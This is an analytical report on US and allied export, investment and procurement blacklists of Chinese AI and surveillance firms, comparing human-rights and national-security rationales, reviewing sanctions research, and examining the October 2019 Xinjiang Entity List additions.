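# Human-Rights and National-Security Rationales for Restricting Foreign AI Companies

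## The lists, the two rationales and how to compare them

Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have restricted trade, investment and procurement with foreign companies, most of them Chinese, that make artificial intelligence, surveillance equipment and chips. In some official notices, the governments accuse a company of helping a state abuse human rights, especially those of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China's Xinjiang region. In others, they call a company a danger to national security, usually because of its ties to China's armed forces. A few companies have faced both accusations.

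The reason given for a restriction might affect whether allied governments restrict the same company, whether the restriction lasts, and how much the company suffers. Testing this requires separating the reason from the legal instrument that goes with it, which is hard because the US government runs several blacklists under different rules. Jon Bateman, in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), warns that using the term "blacklists" loosely mixes up separate legal powers, agencies and effects. He gives the example of SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, and Hytera, which makes two-way radios. Both were among the most heavily restricted Chinese technology companies at the time, but no single restriction applied to both. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, faced nearly all the restrictions that applied to either company, plus others that applied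 to neither.

### Five lists

The Entity List matters most to a company that needs American chips or software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, which makes the decisions and also includes State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. To list a foreign party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted, or may well act, against US security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*.

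After a listing, nobody may send the company items subject to US export rules without a licence, and BIS commonly announces that it will presume denial. The licence requirement also applies to resellers outside the United States, as *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains. For some companies, including Huawei, a further rule extends the requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. BIS has confirmed in its guidance that the conduct behind a listing need not involve American goods, so the committee could list a company for what it does inside China with Chinese-made cameras.

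Getting off the Entity List is difficult. The company writes to the committee's chair, and BIS may remove it if it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to start again. But the committee adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, as BIS restated in *Additions to the Entity List* (2023), so a single department can keep a company on the list whatever the original reason was. How far the list covers subsidiaries is unsettled. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending listings to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

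The Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List) restricts investment. President Biden created it in June 2021 by an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (2021). The Treasury secretary chooses the companies after consulting the State Department and, if the secretary sees fit, the Defense Department. US persons may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, funds that hold them or derivatives based on them. The ban starts 60 days after a company is listed, but for 365 days investors may still sell to divest.

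This tool is narrow in practice. Americans may keep the shares they already hold, continue trading goods and services with the company, and invest in its subsidiaries unless Treasury has named those too. *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, published by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions, covers these rules.

Congress requires the Defense Department to publish the Section 1260H list every year until the end of 2030, naming "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the list's first years as "name and shame", when American companies considered cutting ties with listed companies even though those ties remained legal. Congress has since attached penalties. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon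 may not sign or renew contracts with a listed company. From June 30, 2027, it also may not buy goods or services that include those of a listed company, though components are exempt. The June 2026 list has 188 entities, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026).

A company can submit evidence and ask the Pentagon to reconsider its listing, or it can sue. In August 2026, a federal judge blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company that had sued (CNA, *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm*, 2026). The Pentagon removed the company from the list in November but reserved the right to put it back (Yicai Global, *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List*, 2026).

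The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, keeps the Covered List of equipment that the government judges a security risk. Listed equipment cannot get the authorisation that new models need before they go on sale in the United States. The FCC may add equipment only if a national security agency, another executive body that the law specifies, or Congress has determined that it poses such a risk. DLA Piper notes that the FCC also often cites the Section 1260H list when it weighs equipment applications.

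The last and harshest list is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which OFAC also runs. It freezes a party's assets and bars US persons from dealing with that party at all. To get off any OFAC list, a company must file a petition showing either that circumstances have changed or that the listing never had a sufficient basis. Since June 2026, companies have filed these petitions through an online portal, which Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* describes. According to OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide*, a company listed on several grounds must defeat every one of them, so a government that adds a second reason makes the listing harder to undo.

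| List | Who decides | What a listing restricts | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Interagency committee under Commerce | Supply of items subject to US export rules | Any supplier, in the US or abroad |
| NS-CMIC List | Treasury | Trade in the company's securities | US persons |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | Pentagon contracts and purchases | The Pentagon and its contractors |
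| FCC Covered List | National security agencies, other specified executive bodies or Congress; the FCC publishes | New sales authorisations for the equipment | Sellers of that equipment in the US |
| SDN List | Treasury | All dealings; assets frozen | US persons |

### Reasons, motives and the wording of notices

The *stated rationale* of a restriction is the reason the government gives in the official notice. In a human-rights rationale, the government cites harm to people as the company's offence. In March 2023, Commerce listed five electronics companies in Xinjiang as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In a national-security rationale, the government cites a threat to the United States or a contribution to a rival's military strength. The Pentagon's entire published reason for listing Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is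 that it is "indirectly affiliated" with the People's Liberation Army.

A *motive* is different from a stated rationale, and governments rarely publish it. Bateman counts nine objectives behind US technology restrictions on China, including gaining general leverage over Beijing and shaping opinion at home. An agency is unlikely to put either of those in a listing notice. WuXi AppTec claimed in its lawsuit that its designation was "the product of political pressure". The Pentagon published an updated Section 1260H list in February 2026 and withdrew it at once without explanation. The June version was almost the same, except that two big memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, stayed on the list. Outsiders can guess at the cause, but allies, judges and customers see the notice, so the effects one can study are those of the stated rationale.

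In US export law, the line between the two rationales depends partly on how the rules are worded. The test for the Entity List is conduct "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States", and human rights fall under foreign policy. BIS opened the list to this broad class of conduct in a 2008 rule so that it could reach buyers whom the older, weapons-centred criteria missed. According to CSIS, October 2019 was the first time the government expressly invoked human rights as a foreign policy interest to list anyone. In March 2023 BIS added "the foreign policy interest of the protection of human rights" to the regulation and called this a confirmation of its longstanding position. It cited notices from 2012 and 2014 that had already mentioned human rights abuses among the possible grounds, the purposes Congress set out in ECRA, and a 2022 appeals court ruling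 in its favour.

The same 2023 notice shows how much room the drafters have in choosing a rationale. Alongside the Xinjiang companies, the committee listed five firms that sold or serviced military equipment for Burma's junta. It could have cited arms supply alone, because the regulation's illustrative grounds already include servicing conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, with no mention of human rights. Instead, it wrote that the equipment enabled human-rights abuses and aerial attacks on civilians. The wording made no difference to the restrictions, since all eleven entities in the notice, including Nicaragua's national police, got the same licence requirement and presumption of denial.

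A rule's summary is therefore a poor guide to why a particular company was listed. When BIS added 70 entities in five countries in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), the summary used the same joint phrase about security "or" foreign policy. To classify a listing, one has to read the paragraph on that company.

The other lists leave less choice between the two rationales, or blur the distinction further. In the 2021 order behind the NS-CMIC List, Biden treated a human-rights concern as a security one, declaring that Chinese surveillance technology used for repression threatened the "national security, foreign policy, and economy" of the United States. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2021) referred to companies that undermine "security or democratic values". The formal test for listing is only whether a company works in China's defence or surveillance technology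 sector, but OFAC says separately that it expects to target firms whose products serve repression. Bateman similarly counts resistance to Chinese repression among the national security objectives.

The Section 1260H criteria do not include human rights. To list a company, the Pentagon must find that it has ties to listed Chinese state, military or security bodies, or that it contributes to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of joining civilian industry to the defence sector. Commerce had listed SenseTime, Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) also lists all four, but for different reasons. SenseTime's are an indirect affiliation with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry. Hikvision's include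 a direct affiliation with the army and a government award as a "Single Champion" manufacturer. The notice does not mention Xinjiang. This does not show that the Pentagon cared less about Xinjiang, because the statute did not allow it to cite Xinjiang as a ground.

### What would count as evidence

Allied participation means that another government restricts the same company, whatever reason it gives. The useful facts are which governments acted, when, with what tool and for what stated reason. A restriction that soon follows a US notice and repeats its reason is better evidence that the reason influences allies than one a government decided on independently years later. Compliance by foreign companies needs separate treatment, because a Dutch or Japanese reseller that stops shipping American parts to a listed firm may only be obeying US re-export rules, without any decision by its own government.

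A listing's durability is partly legal and partly political. In court, the type of list largely determines the standard of review. Courts review Section 1260H listings under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), asking whether the agency explained its decision and supported it with evidence. Entity List decisions are exempt from this review, as Shi (2026) notes in *Challenging National Security List Designations in U.S. Courts*. Judges can overturn them only under *ultra vires* review, if the agency plainly broke a clear statutory limit. So if a human-rights listing on the Entity List is upheld and a Pentagon security listing is struck down, the standard of review may be the whole explanation. Shi attributes the few victories of listed parties to inadequate records, agencies that exceeded their statutes, and opaque procedure. These flaws can occur under either rationale, although the two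 may require different evidence, perhaps police contracts for human rights and ownership charts for security.

Political durability is whether a restriction survives bargaining. The best evidence would be a negotiation in which a government has both human-rights and national-security listings and gives up one kind first. A listing that stays in place is weaker evidence, because removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote.

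Evidence of the effects on a company comes from its sales, share price, supplies and investors, preferably compared with those of similar companies that were not put on a list. When a company loses access to chips after an Entity List notice, the licence requirement is the cause, and the same loss would follow from any stated reason. The stated reason can matter more to those the law doesn't bind, such as a foreign city that drops a camera supplier or a European fund that sells its shares. The early Section 1260H list comes closest to a test of the stated reason alone, because it had almost no legal force. However, its stated reasons were only ever about security, so there is no human-rights counterpart to compare it with. Share prices also make it hard to isolate the effect of a label. WuXi AppTec rose about 6 percent in Hong Kong on the day it announced its removal, according to Zhang (2026),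 *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. That rise combines relief from the label with relief from the contract bans and from further funding limits on listed biotechnology firms.

### Four things that change together

The two rationales are hard to compare mainly because rationale, legal tool, type of company and date tend to change together. Commerce issues the human-rights notices, mostly against surveillance firms. The Pentagon's list includes shipbuilders, battery makers and chip plants, always on security grounds. The legal effect of a tool can also change over time, so a Section 1260H listing in late 2026 has different consequences from one in 2022. The 2021 order on securities made several changes at once. According to a legal commentary, JD Supra's *President Biden Issues Executive Order*, it added repression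 as a ground, introduced a new test for listing and made Treasury primarily responsible for decisions it had previously shared with the Defense Department. If listings held up better afterwards, any of the three changes could be the cause.

Some comparisons hold part of this constant. The first looks at one company listed under both rationales, such as SenseTime or Hikvision, which Commerce listed over Xinjiang in 2019 and the Pentagon later listed as Chinese military companies. The company's business stays roughly the same, but the tool and the date differ, and the company may already have lost American suppliers and customers by the second listing. A small effect from the second listing might only reflect those earlier losses.

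Another comparison looks at one tool used under two rationales. The Entity List suits this well, because the licence terms can be identical whether the notice cites Xinjiang or weapons programmes. But the companies listed under each rationale differ. A camera maker that can buy substitute chips will cope better with the same licence rule than a company that needs the most advanced ones, and the gap would look like an effect of the rationale unless the comparison allowed for it.

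The remaining comparison is between countries that restrict the same company for different reasons, as has happened with Hikvision's cameras. It is the most direct way to study allied participation, since the product is the same everywhere. But the reason a government gives also depends on the laws it has. If it can ban a camera from government buildings on security grounds but has no statute for banning it over human rights, it will cite security in its notice, even if ministers were concerned about human rights in Xinjiang.

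## What sanctions research says about stated reasons

Political scientists and economists have studied sanctions for decades, but mostly those imposed by one country on another. Research on blacklisted companies is newer and deals mainly with their performance. Scholars also tend to sort sanctions by goal, legal programme or type of target, none of which is quite the same as the reason given in an official notice. Their work still gives some idea of whether a restriction justified by human rights or one justified by security should attract more allies, last longer or do a company more harm.

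### Success by stated goal

*The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024), a London School of Economics discussion paper, provides the broadest comparison of sanctions by goal, using sanctions from the Global Sanctions Data Base imposed between 1993 and 2022. According to its abstract, sanctions meant to prevent or end wars have a significant deterrent effect, as do sanctions against terrorism, while sanctions over human rights tend to fail. However, the paper's regressions don't support the conclusion that governments get better results when they act for security reasons.

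For each goal, Djankov and Su chose an indicator of whether things had improved in the target country. They used conflict deaths for sanctions meant to end a war, and for human rights they used a civil-liberty index from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy and rights. They scaled every indicator from 0 to 1, reversing those such as deaths so that higher always means better. They then estimated how the indicator differs when a country is under the relevant kind of sanction, controlling for population, fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. For sanctions by the United States alone, they also controlled for how friendly Americans consider the target.

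| Goal of the sanction | Indicator (higher is better) | All sanctions | US sanctions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a war | Conflict deaths, reversed | −0.052* | −0.066 |
| Stop terrorism | Terrorism deaths, reversed | −0.047 | −0.146* |
| Prevent a war | Fragile state index, reversed | −0.038* | −0.030 |
| Human rights | Civil liberty | −0.061* | −0.048* |
| Democracy | Electoral democracy | −0.036* | −0.033 |
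| Territorial conflict | State control of territory | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Policy change | Regulatory quality | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Destabilise a regime | Political stability | −0.250* | −0.380* |

*Estimates from Djankov and Su. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5 percent level.*

Sanctions that worked should have a positive number, but no goal has a significant positive one. Sanctions to end wars (−0.052) look about as bad as sanctions over human rights (−0.061). The abstract's claim would fit the table if Djankov and Su had not reversed the death counts, because a negative number would then mean fewer deaths. This may explain the contradiction. Their results section concludes that sanctions "do not associate with positive outcomes". Governments arguably achieved only one goal, destabilising a regime, since political stability is much lower in sanctioned countries, but the abstract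 counts this among the failures.

The negative numbers don't show that sanctions make things worse, either. Governments impose sanctions when a war is getting bloodier or a crackdown is under way, so bad years and sanctioned years coincide even if the sanctions do nothing. Comparing a country with itself in other years controls for its lasting features but not for this timing. The record also leaves out threats that worked, because the government never had to impose the sanction.

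Selection also affects which countries are sanctioned for human-rights reasons. Djankov and Su count 277 episodes of human-rights sanctions, 102 of them by the United States alone, and find that these go mostly to countries with poor civil liberties. But they write that the United States disproportionately targets its political enemies. Their evidence is weak, since their measure of friendliness has an estimated effect of zero on who receives human-rights sanctions. If they are right, the countries the United States sanctions over human rights are partly those with which it already had security disputes, and these may be the least likely to concede.

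A more basic difficulty in applying these results to AI and chip companies is that Djankov and Su measure whether a country behaves better, while an Entity List notice may aim only to keep American technology from a company. Such a listing can achieve its aim without changing policing in Xinjiang, yet it would count as a failure by their measure. Security listings often aim only to deny access to technology, so scoring both security and human-rights listings by changes in Chinese policy would make the human-rights ones look worse simply because their stated aims are broader.

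### Which targets allies copy

Targets of sanctions can often take their business elsewhere. Djankov and Su cite a study finding that Iranian exporters redirected two-thirds of their non-oil exports to other countries after sanctions in 2008. How much a restriction hurts therefore depends partly on how many governments join in.

The best count for human-rights sanctions comes from *Multilateral Magnitsky Sanctions at Five Years* (2022), a report by four non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaign for such measures. Magnitsky-style sanctions freeze the assets of named people or bodies anywhere in the world, and ban the people from travelling, over human-rights abuse or corruption. They are named after Sergei Magnitsky, who died in a Russian prison in 2009 after uncovering a huge fraud. The NGOs reviewed every use of these programmes by the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom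 and the European Union and found 761 separate targets. Only 11 percent were on more than one of the four lists. The figure was 15 percent for the 455 human-rights targets and 6 percent for corruption cases.

Other governments matched human-rights sanctions more often than corruption sanctions, but the difference comes mostly from the American list. Of the US human-rights targets, 23 percent had also been sanctioned by at least one other government, compared with 3 percent of the US corruption targets. On Canada's list the order was reversed, with 19 percent for human rights and 36 percent for corruption, although Canada had sanctioned few people for corruption. Two episodes also account for most of the American figure. Every US human-rights target that exactly two other governments had matched was a Saudi involved in the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The only targets that all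 four governments had sanctioned were four Chinese officials involved in abuses against Uyghurs. Washington had listed two of them in July 2020 and added the other two in March 2021, when its three partners listed all four in a coordinated action. Together, the Saudi and Chinese cases make up about 15 of the 23 percentage points. The American figure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that human-rights reasons generally persuade other governments to join.

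The type of target may also explain part of the gap. Companies and other organisations made up 56 percent of American Magnitsky targets, against 4 percent of Canada's and 6 percent of Britain's. The NGOs attribute most of this difference to the US practice of listing whole networks of companies that a corrupt person owns. If allies are generally slower to list companies than people, corruption sanctions would look unpopular simply because they target more companies.

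CSIS's *The Coordination Gap*, published in 2026, suggests that allies are slower to list companies. Brad Spicher compared the SDN List, the US Treasury's asset-freeze list, with the EU and UK sanctions lists. The EU or UK had also listed 74 percent of the more than 1,900 people Washington had listed under its Russia programme, but only 31 percent of the more than 4,300 entities. The pattern held across other programmes. This finding is especially useful for studying restrictions on AI companies because nearly all the targets are entities.

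The two percentages work out at roughly 1,400 people and 1,300 entities, so allies listed about as many entities as people. The rate for entities is low mainly because the American list is so long, so it doesn't show that Europeans object to sanctioning companies. Spicher makes a similar point about the overall figures. Between the 2000s and the 2020s, US listings rose about 13-fold while the matched share stayed flat, so allies also listed many more targets than before.

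Alignment varied far more between programmes than between the legal authorities inside them. European governments had matched about 65 percent of US listings over Myanmar and fewer than 1 percent of those over Cuba. American governments have long criticised the rulers of both countries over human rights, so human-rights complaints alone can hardly explain the difference. European governments disagree with Washington about Cuba and maintain measures to blunt the American sanctions. Spicher found no clear pattern by US legal authority, though the authorities with the most alignment tended to be ones that Washington had used sparingly, against individuals, on matters that already concerned Europe.

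Matching was high in the year of a shock such as the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but had halved by the second year afterward. On Iran, the EU and Britain typically took from 200 to more than 400 days to follow an American listing.

Both datasets have important gaps. The NGOs counted only programmes with worldwide scope, so they missed matches where one government used a Magnitsky law and another used a country-specific sanctions programme. They did not estimate a correction for this. The omission affects Canada's results most, because Canada used its global programmes for Belarus and Venezuela, while the others mostly used country programmes. The NGOs also had no security cases to compare with the human-rights ones. Spicher's data include security programmes, but only for asset freezes and only for the EU and UK as partners. They omit the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military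 companies and the bans on network equipment, as well as Japan, Australia and Canada. A legal authority is also at best a rough proxy for a stated reason, since one authority can cover several.

Whether an ally can copy a human-rights measure also depends on its laws. The NGOs counted at least 12 jurisdictions with Magnitsky-style programmes. Japan has discussed such a law since 2020, but the process had stalled by the time of *Unilateral human rights sanctions* (Silingardi, 2026), a legal comparison of the American, EU, British, Canadian and Australian regimes. The EU has had its regime since December 2020 and used it 23 times in the first two years. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member states, so a single government can keep a company off the list. Silingardi argues that these regimes choose targets selectively, rely on an exceptional degree of coordination, and in practice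 stigmatise people more reliably than they change behaviour. That argument is mostly about individuals and officials, but it may apply better to companies, which have customers and investors who care about stigma.

### Public support in the sanctioning countries

A stated reason could also matter because voters like it. In *Human Rights Violations and Public Support for Sanctions*, Arı and Sonmez (2021) surveyed 1,009 people in Britain and 992 in the United States in July 2020. In this conjoint experiment, each respondent compared five pairs of invented countries that abuse human rights and chose which country in each pair their government should sanction.

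The countries differed at random in seven respects, including the type of abuse, the effect of sanctions on food prices at home, the harm to the target's leaders and to its people, and how many of 192 countries supported the sanctions. Because the features varied independently, Arı and Sonmez could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a respondent picked a country, averaged over the other features.

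The type of abuse mattered most. Forced child labour and torture in detention each raised the chance by 25 percentage points compared with restrictions on a minority's language and religion. Censorship had no more effect than those restrictions, and limits on abortion or equal marriage had less. This complicates the case of Xinjiang, where governments have accused China of religious restrictions, mass detention and forced labour. A notice that emphasises religious restrictions might win much less public support than one that emphasises detention, though both are human-rights reasons. Support may vary more among human-rights reasons than between human-rights and security reasons, and grouping the former under one label would hide this.

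Respondents also preferred sanctions that other countries supported. Compared with a sanction that no other country supported, support from 20 countries raised the chance that respondents would back it by 6 points, and support from 170 raised it by 15. Low food-price inflation at home raised it by only 4 points. Allied participation may therefore increase public support as well as result from the stated reason, and a restriction that starts with several governments could last longer because of this effect alone.

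Whether earlier sanctions had worked made no meaningful difference to support for new ones. Arı and Sonmez take this as a sign that people want to punish abusers regardless of the outcome. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017), in *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, had found that support rises when people expect sanctions to be effective. Both results can be right, because how a country responded to past sanctions is different from how well people expect new ones to work. This leaves open how much voter support a government loses if a human-rights listing visibly achieves nothing.

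A limitation of the British and American experiment is that even people who opposed all sanctions had to pick a country. The results therefore show which abuses people would punish first, but they are weak evidence of how many want sanctions at all. Every case was about human rights, so nobody had to choose between an abuser and a military threat.

Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, found in a survey experiment that Americans who read messages from the United Nations or the campaign group Human Rights Watch about human-rights abuses became more willing to sanction the governments responsible. Violations of what political scientists call physical integrity, such as torture and killing, moved people more than restrictions on civic freedoms. The main reason for the shift was concern that America's standing would suffer if it did nothing.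 People therefore responded to a moral message partly out of national self-interest, which does not fit neatly with the usual contrast between moral and self-interested reasons.

Research on security reasons has instead focused mostly on buying and trading. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, ran survey experiments in Britain on the technology rivalry between the United States and China, and in Taiwan on threats to its semiconductor industry. British respondents preferred technology from friendly countries, a pattern Singer calls a friendshoring logic. Taiwanese respondents became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced competition from an adversary. So alliances affect what the public in an allied country wants to buy, even before a government gives an official reason for a ban. *When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested among 2,365 Germans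 whether correcting mistaken beliefs about the extent of Chinese investment changes what people want done about it. The study did not vary the justification for a restriction.

Companies in allied countries do not necessarily oppose security restrictions. Naoi, Ito and Jinji (2026), in *Geopolitics, Supply Chains, and Firms' Demand for Economic Security Policies*, surveyed 1,855 Japanese manufacturers between April and June 2025 about tighter regulation to secure supplies of important goods. About 15 percent thought it would be good for their own company, 9 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest took no side. A larger share, 33 percent, said it would be good for Japan's national interest. Companies with more affiliates in China were more favourable. Naoi and colleagues think such companies want the government to coordinate a move that none of them can afford to make alone.

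Only about one in eight of the companies contacted replied, and the survey was not anonymous, so some managers may have given the patriotic answer. A rule to secure supplies also suits Japanese businesses better than a ban on selling to a Chinese customer would. Even so, the survey gives little support to the idea that businesses in an allied country will always resist policies justified by security.

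Bauerle Danzman (2025) theorises that companies lose some of their usual influence over an economic regulation when politicians succeed in presenting it as essential for defence. If that is right, a security reason should help a restriction survive lobbying, whether or not the public is enthusiastic. In a Verasight (2025) poll of 1,000 American adults, about two-thirds thought that US technology sanctions were not working or were counterproductive.

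None of these experiments compares how people respond to a human-rights reason and a security reason for the same restriction on the same company. This comparison is missing both in the United States and in allied countries, where it would matter most. It would not be hard to make. Researchers could describe a ban on a Chinese camera maker to people in Germany, Japan and Britain, tell some that the company helps police Uyghurs, tell others that it has ties to the Chinese army, and give the rest no reason. Testing officials or procurement managers would be better still, because they make the decisions. For now, claims that one reason persuades allies better than the other rest on comparing studies with different questions and participants.

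### Audiences in the target country

A company's government and customers at home also respond to a listing, and their response affects how much it hurts the company. Several experiments suggest that pressure from abroad pushes people towards their own government. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which learning of US protectionism lowered support for trade, partly because people wanted to retaliate against the United States. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some Chinese internet users of the technology conflict, including US sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and those users became more willing to share their personal data. This could benefit an AI company, which needs data,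 but the experiment measured stated willingness straight after the reminder, and the effect may fade.

*The Political Economy of Trade and Investment Restrictions in High-Tech Sectors* (Li, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of a stated security reason. It surveyed 1,127 managers of Chinese companies. Managers who read a national-security justification for restrictive trade and investment policies supported those policies about 15 percent more than those who did not. Managers of larger, more innovative and more international companies were no more resistant to the justification than others, although their companies have the most to lose from closing markets.

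As Naoi and colleagues describe it, their experiment tested the government's own justification for its restrictive policy, which in this setting appears to mean Beijing's. The result therefore bears on Chinese retaliation, not on how Chinese managers react to an American security listing. If China answers such a listing with restrictions and justifies them on security grounds, its companies may go along more readily than their commercial interests would suggest. The experiment had no human-rights arm, so it can't show whether Beijing would find it easier to rally companies against one American reason than the other.

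Liou's dissertation has the closest comparable evidence on human rights. A survey experiment in India showed people competing accounts of foreign human-rights sanctions, in which the sanctioning country described them as a defence of rights and the target government described them as an attack on its sovereignty. Support for human rights and sympathy for protesters both fell. The main explanation was that people came to see the sanctioning country as a threat. This suggests that justifying sanctions on human-rights grounds can harm the cause of human rights when the target government can respond.

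India is a democracy where people hear many views, while the Chinese government controls far more of what its citizens read about Xinjiang. The official account might persuade people even more easily in China, but Liou's experiment doesn't test this. Liou also didn't compare the human-rights account with a security one, and people might see a country that sanctions theirs over security as an even greater threat.

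Many people in the target country don't believe the stated reason. Morning Consult's *American Companies Risk Boycotts in China if Biden Bans TikTok* reported an April 2023 poll that asked 1,000 Chinese adults why Washington wanted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Washington's stated reason was national security. Respondents could pick two reasons. A quarter chose a desire to constrain China, 20 percent chose bias against Chinese companies, 19 percent chose concern about data privacy and 16 percent chose national security. It is unknown whether the same people would find a human-rights reason more believable, but those who suspect that a security ban is meant to contain China would probably suspect the same of a ban that cites the treatment of Uyghurs.

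Framing has had more success in experiments on the European Union's financial sanctions against its own members. *International sanctions and domestic backlash* (Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, 2026) reports conjoint experiments in Hungary and Poland in which support rose when sanctions were presented as protecting the rule of law, and also when the domestic opposition backed them. Each mattered about as much as a fair procedure. But *Enforcement and public opinion*, a survey experiment with a nationally representative Polish sample, found that arguments about deterrence or the fairness of the procedure did not change how legitimate people found the sanctions. Telling people that most Poles supported judicial independence did make the sanctions seem more legitimate. Reasons seem to work better when people hear that their compatriots share them. That is hard to achieve in China, which has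 no legal opposition to endorse an American listing.

Backlash isn't inevitable either. *Pressures From Home and Abroad* (Liou, Murdie and Peksen, 2023) compared countries over time and found that sanctions made nonviolent campaigns against governments more likely to succeed, especially when the sanctions were costly or came from several governments. This probably differs from the backlash Liou found among Indian respondents because that study measured individual attitudes, not whether organised movements won concessions. No such movement can operate openly in Xinjiang, so the more hopeful finding has little relevance there.

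### Predictions the cases can test

If allies treat technology companies as they have treated other targets, human-rights notices will lead them to sanction officials and mostly leave the companies alone. The Xinjiang listings offer a test. If other governments soon restricted the same camera and facial-recognition companies and cited the same abuses, that would be evidence that the human-rights reason influenced them. Matching by allies tends to halve by the second year after an event, so a much later restriction with a security reason should count for much less. The spyware cases are a harder test because some of the companies come from friendly countries. By late 2022, neither Canada nor the EU had used its Magnitsky-style sanctions on anyone in an allied country, and the United States had done so in only 5 percent of its cases. If several allies nonetheless acted against spyware companies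 over human rights, that would be strong evidence that the reason itself influenced them.

Alternatively, allies' own laws and interests may determine nearly everything about their restrictions. Governments would then restrict the companies whose products they were already buying, under whatever statute they have, and their notices would show little trace of the American reason. Comparing Huawei with the camera makers can help test this, because allies restricted both but had a far greater practical stake in their phone networks. Japan is also a useful case because, without a Magnitsky law, it can't easily copy a human-rights sanction, even if its ministers fully agree with the American reason.

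The research gives conflicting predictions about which listings are more likely to survive politically. Bauerle Danzman's theory implies that businesses will find it harder to lobby against security listings, so human-rights listings should be dropped first when Washington wants a trade deal. The evidence that voters support punishing abusers even when sanctions don't work suggests the opposite, because a president who drops a human-rights listing can't easily justify it by saying the listing achieved nothing. I lean towards the first prediction, since few voters follow the Entity List, but only a negotiation that covered both kinds of listing would settle the question.

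Courts get little attention in this literature. Silingardi complains that the standards for listing and delisting are often vague, which could help either the agency or the company in court. A company can hardly prove that an agency broke a rule with no definite content, but a judge who demands a reasoned explanation may find that there isn't one. The safest prediction is that two listings with different stated reasons will have similar outcomes if judges apply the same standard of review.

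If Silingardi is right about stigma, European pension funds, universities and city councils will probably avoid a company accused of helping repression more than one accused of military ties, even where the legal restrictions are identical. The stated reason should make little difference to sales inside China, because Chinese customers tend to rally against American pressure and doubt the official explanation. A human-rights listing might therefore do little damage to a company that earns nearly all its money in China and can replace its American chips, but it could hurt one that relies on foreign investors before any legal restriction takes effect.

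## The October 2019 Xinjiang listings and the court ruling that upheld their ground

On October 7, 2019, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang, including six of China's best-known AI and camera companies, Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Commerce had never openly used the list for human rights before, so the case shows what happens when the United States restricts AI companies for that reason alone. Nine months later Commerce listed a textile mill over a similar accusation. The mill sued, and a federal appeals court ruled on whether human rights is a lawful ground for a listing.

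### One charge against 28 bodies

Twenty of the 28 are police bodies: Xinjiang's regional Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies: the six above, Meiya Pico, which makes software for extracting data from phones, and a less-known firm, Yixin. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the interagency committee that decides listings drew one distinction between the two groups, finding that the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities.

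The committee made the same accusation against all 28 listed entities, tying them to human rights abuses in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It didn't cite a contract, product or date for any company. It based its findings on foreign policy alone and mentioned national security only when stating the general test for listing. Few later notices about AI companies separate the two reasons so clearly.

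Suppliers need a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to US export rules. No standing exceptions apply, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a law firm's alert to exporters, notes that this covers ordinary commercial goods as well as sensitive ones. Goods made abroad generally fall under the rules only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value. For some military, satellite and encryption items any amount is enough, and the rules also cover certain foreign products made directly with sensitive US technology. A foreign chip with a fifth of its value from American parts could therefore still reach Megvii legally, unless one of the narrower rules applied. Unlisted subsidiaries were not automatically covered, though BIS expected exporters to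 watch for front companies.

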